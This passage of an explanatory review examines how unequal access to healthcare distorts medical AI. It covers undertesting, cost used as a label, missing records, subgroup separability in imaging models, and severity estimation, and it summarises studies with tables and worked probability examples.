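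To check these results, the researchers simulated patients with ten covariates each. They trained one model on true disease status and another on the flawed labels, then evaluated both against true disease status. As they raised the threshold for testing the higher-risk group, the AUC and cross-AUC gaps both grew. When they raised it for the lower-risk group, the AUC gap never exceeded 0.01, and the cross-AUC gap stayed between 0.04 and 0.06, close to that of the model trained on true disease status. One reason is that the lower-risk group has fewer cases to miss. In the simulations where covariates meant different things in each group, the gaps grew as the groups became less alike and as more patients went untested.

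The proofs assume that the covariates predict the disease perfectly and that doctors test everyone above a fixed level of risk. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well these assumptions describe real clinics. Their results also apply only to how models rank patients, so a model without a performance gap can still underestimate everybody's risk. The patients whose disease went undetected also still have no diagnosis.

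### Testing rates at a Boston hospital

The same researchers looked for unequal testing in MIMIC-IV, a public database of a Boston hospital's records that many developers use to train models. They compared 337,630 admissions of white patients with 80,293 of Black patients and found that Black patients had significantly lower testing rates for seven of nine common tests.

| Test | White patients | Black patients |
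|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 73.7% | 68.2% |
| Basic metabolic panel | 71.3% | 63.7% |
| Blood culture | 15.2% | 13.0% |
| Arterial blood gas | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 27.6% | 26.6% |
| Troponin T (heart damage) | 8.7% | 8.6% |
| D-dimer (blood clots) | 0.21% | 0.25% |

The differences for troponin T and D-dimer could be due to chance. The other differences establish disparate censorship but not undertesting, because the researchers did not compare patients at the same risk, and Black and white patients may have come to the hospital for different reasons. The blood culture gap is still a concern for sepsis models, since some definitions of sepsis require a culture order.

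Chang and colleagues warn that undertesting can lead to more undertesting. In the earlier example, a model that could distinguish the groups might estimate the undertested group's risk at 6% instead of 10%. Doctors who relied on it would order fewer tests for that group and find fewer cases. A later model trained on those records would then estimate an even lower risk, unless its developer corrected for untested patients. This loop is plausible, but the paper doesn't simulate it or show it happening in a hospital.

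### Spending as a measure of need

The best-known case of a distorted label involved spending. Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are limited, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients. According to industry estimates, such software covers about 200 million people in the United States each year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) gained access to the inputs, scores and outcomes of one widely used product.

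The software used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Race was not an input. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

The study by Obermeyer and colleagues covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Among patients at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

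The software's scores corresponded to similar spending in both groups. At the median score, the following year's costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so testing the model only against spending, the label it was trained to predict, would have revealed little wrong. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. The difference was $1,144 after adjusting for which illnesses they had. The software therefore rated patients who received less care as healthier.

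Black patients in the study cost more on average than white patients, at $8,442 against $7,540, but they also had more illnesses. They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. Everyone was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare may have kept some patients away, and that discrimination and distrust may also have contributed. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

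The researchers estimated the effect on the programme by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients near the cut-off were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the proportion of patients above it who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models that differed only in the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic conditions model was worse at forecasting spending. Its highest-risk patients accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the cost model.

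*How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, reports that the manufacturer then confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health. The new label cut the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure.

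A count of chronic conditions measures need better than spending does, but it also depends on access, because a condition is counted only if a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness than white patients, the study understated the difference in health between Black and white patients with the same score.

### What a missing test means

Access to care affects a model's inputs as well as its labels. *Bias in medical AI*, a review, notes that patients of low socioeconomic status receive fewer diagnostic tests for some chronic diseases. They are also more likely to receive care at several institutions, so any one hospital's records are more likely to be incomplete.

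Gaps in medical records also contain information about patients' health. In the Boston study of laboratory tests described earlier, Agniel and colleagues found that the timing of a test order often predicted survival better than the result. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia and found that sicker patients had more data. Patients with severe illness, the fourth class on a standard scale of pre-operative health, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders as patients in the healthiest class.

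A model can learn that a missing test means lower risk, but how much lower depends on access to care. Suppose a well-served group and an underserved group each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. In the well-served group, doctors test 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. That leaves 640 people untested, of whom 10, or 1.6%, are sick. In the underserved group, doctors test 50% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. That leaves 770 people untested, of whom 50, or 6.5%, are sick. A model trained mainly on the well-served group would underestimate the risk of untested people in the underserved group by a factor of about four.

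Many models cannot accept an empty field, so developers often fill the gaps with estimates, a step called imputation. The simplest method inserts the average of the known values. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, examined what this does when groups have different gaps. They identify three causes of such differences:

- Some groups have less access to tests and good care.
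- Medical guidelines may come from research on other groups, so doctors do not collect information that would be relevant.
- Doctors' expectations about a group may influence what they look for.

Filling in missing test results with each group's own average can distort the data more than using one average for everybody, even though it seems fairer. Suppose two groups have the same true average blood sugar, but doctors test people in one group only when they have obvious symptoms of diabetes. That group's recorded values will be high, and filling its gaps with their average will make healthy people look diabetic. An average across both groups would distort the data less. With a different pattern of missing tests, the group's own average could be the better choice.

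Jeanselme and colleagues proved that the observed data alone cannot show which of two common methods for handling missing values is better, because the answer depends on why the values are missing. In simulations and hospital data, no method consistently reduced the differences between groups. Methods with similar overall accuracy sometimes had opposite effects on a disadvantaged group, and developers rarely check for such effects. In a review the paper cites, 65% of machine-learning studies on clinical applications mentioned missing data, but fewer than 10% stated their assumptions about it.

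### Missing diagnoses among people with poor access

Most studies of thin records use race or insurance as a stand-in for access. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in the preprint *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, measured access more directly, using survey answers about access to care from 134,513 participants in the US research programme All of Us who had linked medical records. The numbers that follow come from the preprint, which was later published in *Nature Health* as *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction* (2026).

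In the survey, 42.9% of participants reported trouble affording care in the previous year, and 34.6% had delayed care for reasons including out-of-pocket costs, nervousness and difficulty taking time off work. The researchers called these groups "cost-constrained" and "delayed", and described people with neither problem as having "standard" care. People with poor access were more likely to be young, female, Black or Hispanic. After adjustment for age, they reported higher rates of 14 of the 15 most common conditions.

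The researchers looked for missing diagnoses by comparing the conditions participants reported with those in their medical records. They examined 37 conditions and treated a reported condition with no matching entry as an error in the record. For 29 of 37 conditions, these errors were significantly more common among people with poor access to healthcare.

| | Poor access | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
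| Reported depression missing from the record | 64% | 60% |
| Reported hypertension missing from the record | 47% | 41% |
| Average number of missing diagnoses | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The pattern is consistent, but the differences between the groups are small compared with how much is missing from both. Even among people with standard care, the records lacked most cases of reported depression. One likely reason is that the programme had records only from participating clinics and hospitals. People with poor access also reported more conditions, which partly explains why they had more missing diagnoses on average. In a regression across all the conditions, the estimated effect of poor access was about one percentage point, or two when the researchers used only the previous year of records. Many prediction models use a similarly short window.

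Zink and colleagues then trained a model to predict who would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within two years. It used two years of medical records from 52,046 people with no record of the disease. The best version had an AUC of 0.754, with no significant difference between the access groups. But at a single threshold, its sensitivity was 66.4% for people with standard care, 58.2% for the cost-constrained group and 57.0% for the delayed group. The model also flagged slightly fewer healthy people in the last two groups.

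These results fit a model that ranked people with poor access about as well as everyone else but gave them lower scores. Missing diagnoses could explain the lower scores, since a patient with fewer recorded conditions looks healthier. Age could also explain them. People with poor access were younger on average, and a diabetes model usually gives younger people lower scores even if their records are complete.

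The estimates are also less certain than they look. Only about 310 of the 52,046 people (0.6%) were diagnosed with diabetes during the two years. If one group included 100 of them, chance alone would give its sensitivity a margin of error of almost ten percentage points in either direction. The preprint reports margins of less than one point, which probably leave out most of this uncertainty.

The researchers tried two ways to narrow the gap. Adding an input for whether a person had standard care made little difference, although sensitivity rose slightly in the delayed group. Adding participants' self-reported conditions raised sensitivity in the cost-constrained group from 58.2% to 69.4% and greatly reduced or eliminated the gaps between the groups.

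This is good evidence that the missing information mattered, but the size of the gain is harder to interpret. Zink and colleagues say they added all the self-reported conditions. If diabetes was one of them, some of the improvement may have come from people who already knew they had it and whose diagnosis was entered in their records within two years. For those people, the model would have detected an old diagnosis rather than predicted a new one.

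Participants' own reports are not always accurate, and people may leave out conditions that they do not recognise by name or do not want to disclose. Drug use disorder, for instance, appeared more often in the records than in the survey. The researchers also could not verify the diabetes labels, so some people the model seemed to flag wrongly may have had undiagnosed diabetes. All of Us is not a representative sample of Americans, and most clinics do not routinely collect the self-reported information that helped the model.

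A dementia study offers some evidence on whether poor labels alone could explain such gaps. Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, used five years of medical records to predict dementia in two groups of people from the area around the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Labels for the larger group of 19,572 people came from diagnosis codes. The 3,041 people in the smaller group had been recruited at random for a research study and given detailed cognitive assessments, so their diagnoses depended much less on who sought care.

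Error rates were generally higher for people of lower socioeconomic status in both groups. The gap also appeared among participants whom researchers had assessed directly, so missed diagnoses probably do not explain all of it. Thinner records are one possible cause. The models received a marker for each year without a visit, but the marker cannot replace the information a visit would have provided. The study also excluded people with no records during the five years, who may have had the worst access.

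### A blood pressure model in London

High blood pressure (hypertension) often causes no symptoms, so many people who have it are undiagnosed. The National Health Service (NHS) in North West London commissioned a model to find them and began using it in May 2023. *Evaluation of a National Health Service Machine-Learning Model for Hypertension Case-Finding* (Ihenetu, Alkhatib and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's predictions for 1.8 million people with their medical records over the following year.

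The developers had tried to limit the influence of access. They left out medications and other illnesses so that the model would not favour people who saw doctors often. Instead, they used personal characteristics and census data about the patient's neighbourhood. But the model still estimated the risk of being diagnosed with hypertension, and a diagnosis depends on someone measuring the patient's blood pressure.

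During the year, 81% of the people in the evaluation had neither a blood pressure reading nor a new diagnosis. Ihenetu and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis rather than assume they were healthy. Among the remaining 341,238 people, the model had a sensitivity of 62.7% and a false positive rate of 39.3%. Its AUC was 0.67, barely higher than the 0.66 of a simple model that used only age, gender, ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation.

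Age strongly influenced whom the model flagged. It flagged 96.2% of people aged 70 to 79 but only 17 of the 485,253 in their thirties. Doctors diagnosed hypertension that year in 1,288 people in their thirties, or 2.2% of those with a known result.

The table compares some of the other groups without adjusting for age. A person's status is "known" if they had a reading or a new diagnosis during the year.

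| Group | Status known | Flagged by the model | Diagnosed, among those with known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.0% | 38.4% | 5.8% |
| Asian | 20.5% | 28.1% | 5.2% |
| White | 19.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Most deprived tenth of areas | 22.7% | 32.4% | 5.2% |
| Least deprived tenth of areas | 15.0% | 29.4% | 6.9% |

People in the most deprived areas were more likely to have a known status than people in the least deprived areas, even though one might expect deprivation to mean fewer tests. This does not prove that they had enough tests, because their risk may also have been higher and the figures don't show how doctors treated people at the same risk.

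The model's errors followed a different pattern from those in the diabetes study. Among patients with hypertension, after adjustment for age, gender and deprivation, the odds of being flagged were 1.72 times as high for Black patients as for Asian patients, and 0.15 times as high for white patients. Sensitivity was also higher in deprived areas. But the model made more false alarms in these groups too. Among patients without hypertension, Black patients were the most likely to be flagged and white patients the least. A model that gives a group higher scores will usually find more of its sick members and wrongly flag more of its healthy ones. Poor access therefore does not always lead to low sensitivity, and a developer who checked only sensitivity would have missed the false alarms.

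In the evaluation, an estimated 31.5% to 42.9% of the people the model flagged had hypertension. This range is probably too high because it is based on the prevalence among all adults, including those already diagnosed, whom the model had excluded. Among flagged people with a known status, 7.3% were diagnosed during the year. That figure could be too low because the researchers assumed doctors followed up every high reading.

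Ihenetu and colleagues also repeated the analysis counting everyone without a diagnosis as healthy, the assumption that Chang and colleagues criticise. Sensitivity did not change, because the diagnosed cases were the same, but the false positive rate fell by 17 percentage points. In the main analysis, the model was slightly better at recognising women without hypertension than men without it, but in the repeat analysis it appeared slightly better for men. Hypertension status was known for only 14.4% of men, compared with 24.0% of women, so the assumption added relatively more men to the healthy group, and some of those men probably had undiagnosed hypertension.

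## How a model learns to use group membership

Late diagnosis, missing tests and sparse records all make a patient's group correlate with the disease recorded in the data. A model can use this correlation if group membership helps predict the label and the model's input reveals the group. A chest X-ray has no field for race or insurance, but a model can predict race from the image quite accurately and insurance to some extent.

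### The no-bias condition

Jones and colleagues, who devised the ultrasound example described earlier, split a medical image into two sets of features. The disease causes one set, X_Z, which might include the outline of a tumour. The other set, X_A, reveals the patient's group, for instance through skin colour or the traces of a particular scanner. Z is the disease, A is the group (written G in earlier sections) and Y is the label. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, call data unbiased if

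p(y | x_Z) = p(y | x_Z, x_A)

for all values of the variables. In other words, once a model has taken account of the features that the disease causes, the features that reveal the group do not change the probability of the label. A model trained on such data gains nothing by identifying the group.

If the condition fails, a model predicts the training labels better by using group membership, so better training does not solve the problem. Jones and Glocker call this dataset bias because even a model that made no errors on its training data would have it. Algorithmic bias, by contrast, comes from imperfect training and can make a model perform unevenly even when the data are unbiased.

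The condition fails when group membership is linked to how common the disease is, how it looks or how people label it. Unequal access to healthcare can create all three links.

In a presentation disparity, the same disease looks different in different groups' data. Suppose two areas each scan 100 people with a disease and 100 without it. Doctors in the first area refer patients early, so 60 of the 100 sick patients have a small lump on the scan. Doctors in the second refer patients late, so only 10 have a small lump and most of the others have a large one. In each area, 20 healthy people also have a small, harmless lump. A small lump means a 75% chance of disease in the first area (60 of 80) and a 33% chance in the second (10 of 30). A model that could not tell the areas apart would estimate 64% for both. If each area's scanner leaves a trace in the image, the model can make more accurate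 estimates by learning to recognise the scanner. But if the second area began referring patients early, a small lump there would mean a 75% chance of disease, and the model would still estimate 33%.

In a prevalence disparity, the share of patients with the disease differs between groups. Jones and colleagues describe a model that predicts biopsy results from photographs of skin lesions. Patients enter its training data only if they reach a dermatology clinic. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people with a suspicious mole, and 100 people in each group have cancer. Everyone in the first group sees a dermatologist. In the second group, where appointments are hard to get, 60 people with cancer and 180 without it reach the clinic, mostly because their mole has bled or itched. In the training data, 10% of the first group's patients and 25% of the second's have cancer, although the true share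 is 10% in both groups.

This difference in prevalence changes the probability of cancer for a given photograph. Suppose an irregular edge is three times as common in cancerous moles as in harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing such an edge triples the odds of cancer. In the first group the odds become 3 × 10/90, or 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. In the second they become 3 × 60/180, or 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. A model that could infer the group from skin colour would learn to score the same mole differently in each group. If the photograph left no doubt about the diagnosis, knowing the group would add no information, so prevalence disparities matter most for ambiguous images.

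An annotation disparity arises when people or software label the same condition by different standards. Jones and colleagues imagine a language model that labels chest X-rays from radiologists' reports and makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English. An image model trained on these labels could learn to link the scanners used in Spanish-speaking areas with the language model's mistakes. Undertesting has a similar effect. If it leaves more of one group's cases without a positive label, group membership helps predict the label even when two images look identical.

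Some disparities between groups have good medical reasons. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs, and doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis from a scan. A model could reasonably use sex and age in these cases. But the data can look the same whether a disparity comes from biology or from unequal access to care, so developers need other evidence to identify the cause.

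### Subgroup separability

How far a model can exploit a disparity depends on subgroup separability, or how well its input predicts the patient's group. Jones and Glocker show this by breaking down the probability that the model tries to learn:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) p(a | x)

Here x is the image, and the sum covers every group a. The first term, p(y | x, a), is the probability of the label given the image within one group, in effect a separate diagnostic rule for that group. The second, p(a | x), is the probability that the patient belongs to the group, given the image. The prediction is an average of the groups' rules, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to each group.

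The mole with the irregular edge has a 25% chance of being cancer in one group and a 50% chance in the other. Suppose the developer collects equal numbers of such images from both groups. If the image contains no information about the patient's group, the model averages the two rates and gives every patient with such a mole a score of 37.5%. If the image makes it 90% likely that the patient belongs to the second group, the score is 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 50% = 47.5%. If the image identifies the group with certainty, the score is 25% or 50%, and the model has in effect learned a separate rule for each group.

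Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, measured separability by training models to predict a patient's group instead of a disease. The table shows the average AUC over ten training runs for each of 11 combinations of dataset and patient characteristic.

| Dataset | Images | Sex | Age (under 60, or 60 and over) | Race or skin type |
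|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Retina | 0.642 | 0.812 | – |
| HAM10000 | Skin | 0.723 | 0.803 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin | – | – | 0.891 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MIMIC | Chest X-ray | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

Chest X-rays reveal a lot about all three characteristics, while photographs of the retina reveal little about sex. None of the 11 combinations measures access to care directly.

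### What happens when one group's cases have the wrong label

The same researchers then simulated underdiagnosis. For each combination, they chose one group, such as women or non-white patients, and relabelled a random 25% of its sick members as healthy. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original labels, then tested all of them on the original labels.

Suppose a model learns its training labels accurately and flags anyone with an estimated probability above 50%. If it can identify the mislabelled group, the formula suggests it will estimate three-quarters of the true probability for that group's members. A patient with a true probability of 60% would score 45% and go unflagged, and only patients above about 67% would be flagged. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart and they are equally large, it will reduce everyone's probability by an eighth, and patients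 in both groups will need a true probability above about 57% to be flagged. This harm is milder but affects everyone, and a developer who looked only for differences between groups would miss it.

The results largely fitted this account. Where separability was below 0.9, neither group's accuracy fell significantly. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group mostly kept its accuracy. The exception was the MIMIC data split by sex, where accuracy also fell for men, even though their labels were correct. The researchers think the model learned separate rules for men and women, which left it with fewer examples for each.

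However, all six combinations above 0.9 involve chest X-rays, and all five below 0.9 involve retina or skin images, so other differences between the datasets, such as size, could explain part of the pattern.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided this problem by varying separability within one dataset of 192,090 mammograms. Their models classified breast tissue as dense or not dense. They grouped the images by the machine's manufacturer, which a model could identify perfectly (AUC 1.00). For comparison, they assigned images at random to three equal groups, which a model could not tell apart (AUC 0.50). Then, in one group at a time, they changed the label from dense to not dense for 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories.

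A developer usually chooses a model's threshold on a separate validation set. Stanley and colleagues set theirs so that the model flagged 10% of the images labelled "not dense". They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels containing the same kind of errors as the training data. The table shows the model's sensitivity in the mislabelled group.

| Mislabelled group | No labelling errors | Errors in training labels only | Errors in training and validation labels |
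|---|---|---|---|
| Random third of images | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm (2.7% of images) | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE (8.3%) | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic (89.0%) | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

When the errors affected a random third of the images, sensitivity changed about as much in the other two-thirds as in that third, but when they affected Fujifilm or GE images, most of the harm was limited to that group. Both results fit the theory.

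The Hologic result depends on the threshold. Correct flags on mislabelled images count as false positives, so the developer has to raise the threshold to keep the apparent false-positive rate at 10%. Because Hologic images make up most of the dataset, the threshold rises a lot. Sensitivity also fell to 84.4% for Fujifilm and 82.8% for GE. Developers often take training and validation labels from the same hospital records, so the last column is probably the most realistic.

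A scanner's manufacturer could indicate a patient's access to care if poorer hospitals use different machines. But the study's labelling errors were artificial, and its groups differed in equipment rather than social position.

### Insurance type in normal chest X-rays

Insurance is more closely tied to healthcare access than race or sex is, at least in the United States. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a patient had private or public insurance. The details below come from the study's 2025 preprint.

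The researchers counted both Medicaid and Medicare as public insurance. They excluded patients aged 65 or over, because Medicare covers most people from that age. They also kept only frontal images labelled "no finding" and without support devices, so that the model could not use visible disease to predict insurance type. This left 36,255 images from MIMIC and 6,261 from CheXpert. No patient appeared in both the training and test data. If a patient had had more than one type of insurance, the researchers used the type that implied the lowest socioeconomic status. This applied to fewer than 8% of patients in the MIMIC records.

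They tested three kinds of image model. The table shows each one's AUC.

| Data | DenseNet121 | MedMamba | SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.701 | 0.668 | 0.618 |
| CheXpert | 0.683 | 0.618 | 0.606 |
| MIMIC, white patients only | 0.695 | 0.671 | 0.615 |
| CheXpert, white patients only | 0.654 | 0.581 | 0.585 |
| MIMIC, random insurance labels | 0.501 | 0.506 | 0.481 |

Race seems to explain little of these results. Chen and colleagues tested whether the models could have recognised age, sex or race and guessed the insurance type from those. They trained five models on these three characteristics, without images, and the best reached an AUC of 0.59. Restricting the data to white patients also made little difference to performance in MIMIC. Performance dropped more in CheXpert, but only about 2,500 training images remained.

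Age is harder to rule out. The models without images received only three broad age bands, while an X-ray may reveal age much more precisely. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) had also reported an AUC of 0.70 for insurance. Its model focused on joints and the edges of bones, which suggested that it was using age. Excluding people over 65 only partly solves this problem, because in the MIMIC training data, 43% of patients under 40 had private insurance, compared with 36% of those aged 50 to 64.

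Chen and colleagues also tried to locate the signal by dividing each MIMIC image into nine squares. The MedMamba model had an AUC of 0.668 with the whole image. Blanking out any one square left the AUC between 0.651 and 0.667. With only one square visible, the AUC ranged from 0.592 for the bottom right to 0.638 for the top left. The signal is therefore spread across the image, with somewhat more of it in the upper two-thirds.

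Chen and colleagues consider several possible sources for this signal, including equipment, since patients with different insurance may go to different hospitals or have their X-rays taken on different machines. They doubt that equipment explains the whole signal, because the strongest results came from MIMIC, which covers a single hospital. This argument is weak because MIMIC had nearly six times as many training images as CheXpert, which could explain the better results, and a single hospital can have many machines.

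The route a patient takes through the hospital could also affect their X-ray image. Staff often use a portable machine to X-ray patients who are too ill to stand, and its images differ from standard ones. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that 60.5% of the MIMIC X-rays they studied were portable. Chen and colleagues included both kinds of frontal view. If publicly insured patients were more likely to have portable X-rays, a model could have used this difference.

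Chen and colleagues think that much of the remaining signal comes from patients' bodies. Nutrition, stress, other illnesses and access to care might affect bone density, soft tissue and blood vessels. This is plausible, especially because people under 65 usually qualify for Medicare through disability or kidney failure, so the publicly insured group probably included more people with chronic illness. Patients can be ill even when their X-rays show no finding. But the spread of the signal across the image does not prove that it comes from patients' bodies, because exposure settings also affect the whole image.

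The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. Comparing patients X-rayed on the same machine, from the same angle and in the same department would help. The answer matters because equal access could quickly remove a signal that came from the choice of hospital or machine, but not one that came from years of poor nutrition.

The signal is also fairly weak. An AUC of 0.70 is near the bottom of the range that Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker measured, and they found no significant loss of accuracy at that level in their mislabelling experiment. A disease model could probably only roughly approximate a separate rule for each insurance type, unless its input revealed more about insurance type than a normal X-ray does.

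### Encoding a signal and using it

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show insurance information biases disease predictions. A model encodes a signal if someone can recover it from the model's internal features, the numbers it calculates from an image before making a prediction. It uses the signal if its predictions depend on it. A model that encodes a signal could use it, but does not necessarily do so. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) makes the same point about images of tissue samples.

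Researchers often test whether a trained disease model encodes group membership by freezing the model, replacing its final layer and training the new layer to predict the patient's group. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* used this method and found that disease models for X-rays, eye images and skin images encoded age, race and sex.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) showed in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that being able to predict race from a model's features is weak evidence that the model uses race. They predicted race from the features of a chest X-ray disease model with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the racial group. Features from a network trained only on ordinary photographs gave 0.77 to 0.79, and those from a network with random, untrained weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. General-purpose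 features can therefore reveal race even if the disease model ignores it. Failing to predict race would be more informative, since a model cannot use a signal that its features do not contain.

The mislabelling experiment gives stronger evidence because it compares models trained on different labels. Models trained on the altered labels encoded more group information when the images contained more of it, but models trained on the original labels showed no significant association. Together with the accuracy losses in the mislabelled groups, this suggests that the models used group membership when it helped predict the labels.

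A more direct approach is to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The test in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* varies how strongly a model encodes a characteristic and checks whether performance gaps between groups change with it. Kim and colleagues instead removed a characteristic from the features of six frozen models, retrained a simple classifier for each of ten X-ray findings, and measured how far the AUC fell. They tested 24 characteristics on 230,697 images from 60,518 patients.

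| Characteristic | How well the features predict it (AUC) | Average fall in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The features predicted sex better than any other characteristic, but the classifiers barely used it. How strongly a characteristic correlated with a finding explained 50.6% of the variation in how much the classifiers used it. Among characteristics with only two values, how well the features predicted the characteristic explained less than one percentage point more. Unequal access to healthcare can create such correlations between a group and a recorded disease.

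A performance gap between groups does not prove that a model uses group membership either. In the same study, AUC differed by an average of 0.069 between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups, far more than the 0.0015 lost by removing information about race. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in how findings appear and how common they are in each group. But their method removes only information that a linear model can use. A more flexible model could still recover sex from the altered features with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91, so some disease models may use these characteristics in ways the test missed.

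Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap*, found clearer signs that models use group membership. Removing age and sex together from the features of six models for retina images and chest X-rays worsened disease prediction in all 12 combinations of model and task, lowering the AUC by as much as 0.09. The classifier may have relied on age and sex because they predicted the diagnosis in that dataset, or the disease may resemble ageing in the image, so that removing age also removed signs of disease.

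To distinguish these possibilities, Sharma paired each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that neither characteristic could predict the diagnosis. In the smallest dataset, PAPILA, he could match only on age. After matching, removing age and sex lowered AUC by no more than 0.005 beyond the drop from random removal, too little for his test to detect reliably. This suggests that the original classifiers had relied on the correlation between these characteristics and the diagnosis.

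Sharma calls such reliance a shortcut, but the correlation behind it need not be a spurious one created by unequal access. Glaucoma becomes more common with age. In PAPILA, the healthy participants were also younger than the patients, so part of the correlation came from the choice of participants.

In another experiment, Sharma kept the same 316 eyes with glaucoma and changed only the 2,500 healthy eyes he compared them with. When he chose younger controls, the average age gap between the two groups grew from 5.3 to 9.3 years. The performance drop from removing age and sex rose from 0.030 to 0.058 in one model and from 0.016 to 0.037 in another. The features came from the same frozen models each time, so the change in controls made the classifiers rely more on age and sex. Unequal access to healthcare also changes which people are in the data, although neither Sharma nor Kim and colleagues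 tested whether disease models use insurance type.

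## Estimating severity when groups enter care at different stages

A model that uses group membership can carry an access gap into its predictions, but leaving it out can also make the predictions wrong. In the screening example above, 25% of group A's cancers and 50% of group B's are advanced at diagnosis. Suppose a scan shows a feature that is twice as common in advanced disease as in early disease, so seeing it doubles the odds of advanced disease. In A, the odds rise from 25/75 to 50/75, a probability of 40%. In B, the same feature raises the odds from 50/50 to 100/50, a probability of 67%.

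Suppose a developer trains a model on equal numbers of patients from both groups, and nothing in the input distinguishes the groups. Advanced disease affects 37.5% of these patients overall, and from that baseline the model gives everyone with this feature a risk of 55%. That is about 15 percentage points too high for A's patients and 12 too low for B's.

### A model of hidden severity

Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities*, apply this reasoning to chronic diseases that worsen over years. Doctors cannot observe the severity of such a disease directly, so a disease progression model estimates it from test results and other measurements. In this model, severity follows a straight line:

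Z_t = Z_0 + R·t

Z_0 is the severity at the patient's first recorded visit, t is the time since then, and R is the speed at which the disease worsens. Each measurement depends on severity and some random noise:

X_t = F·Z_t + b + noise

F is the change in the measurement for each extra unit of severity, and b is the measurement's average value when severity is zero. The noise covers measurement error and day-to-day fluctuation.

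The timing of visits is also informative, because sicker people tend to see doctors more often. Chiang and colleagues treat visits as a Poisson process, in which events happen at random at a certain average rate. The rate λ_t changes with the patient's severity:

log λ_t = β₀ + β_Z·Z_t + β_group

The model allows groups to differ in three ways. Patients in one group may start care with more severe disease, so each group has its own average and spread for Z_0. Their disease may worsen faster even under care, so each group has its own average and spread for R. They may also make fewer visits than equally sick patients in other groups, which the model represents with a lower β_group.

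Severity has no natural unit. The researchers therefore choose a reference group (White patients in their heart failure study) and give that group's initial severity an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They also fix the direction of one measurement so that a higher number always means a sicker patient.

### Why measurements cannot also depend on the group

Chiang and colleagues point out that the data could no longer determine the answer if the link between severity and measurements also varied by group. Letting it vary might seem fairer, since the same disease can appear differently in different people.

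The ejection fraction, for example, is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and it falls as this type of heart failure gets worse. Suppose it averages 40% at the first visit in the reference group and 35% in another group, and each unit of severity lowers it by 10 points. If a given severity produces the same average ejection fraction in both groups, the second group starts care half a unit sicker. But if b can differ between groups, the second group might be no sicker and have ejection fractions 5 points lower at every severity. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and data from more patients would not show which is right.

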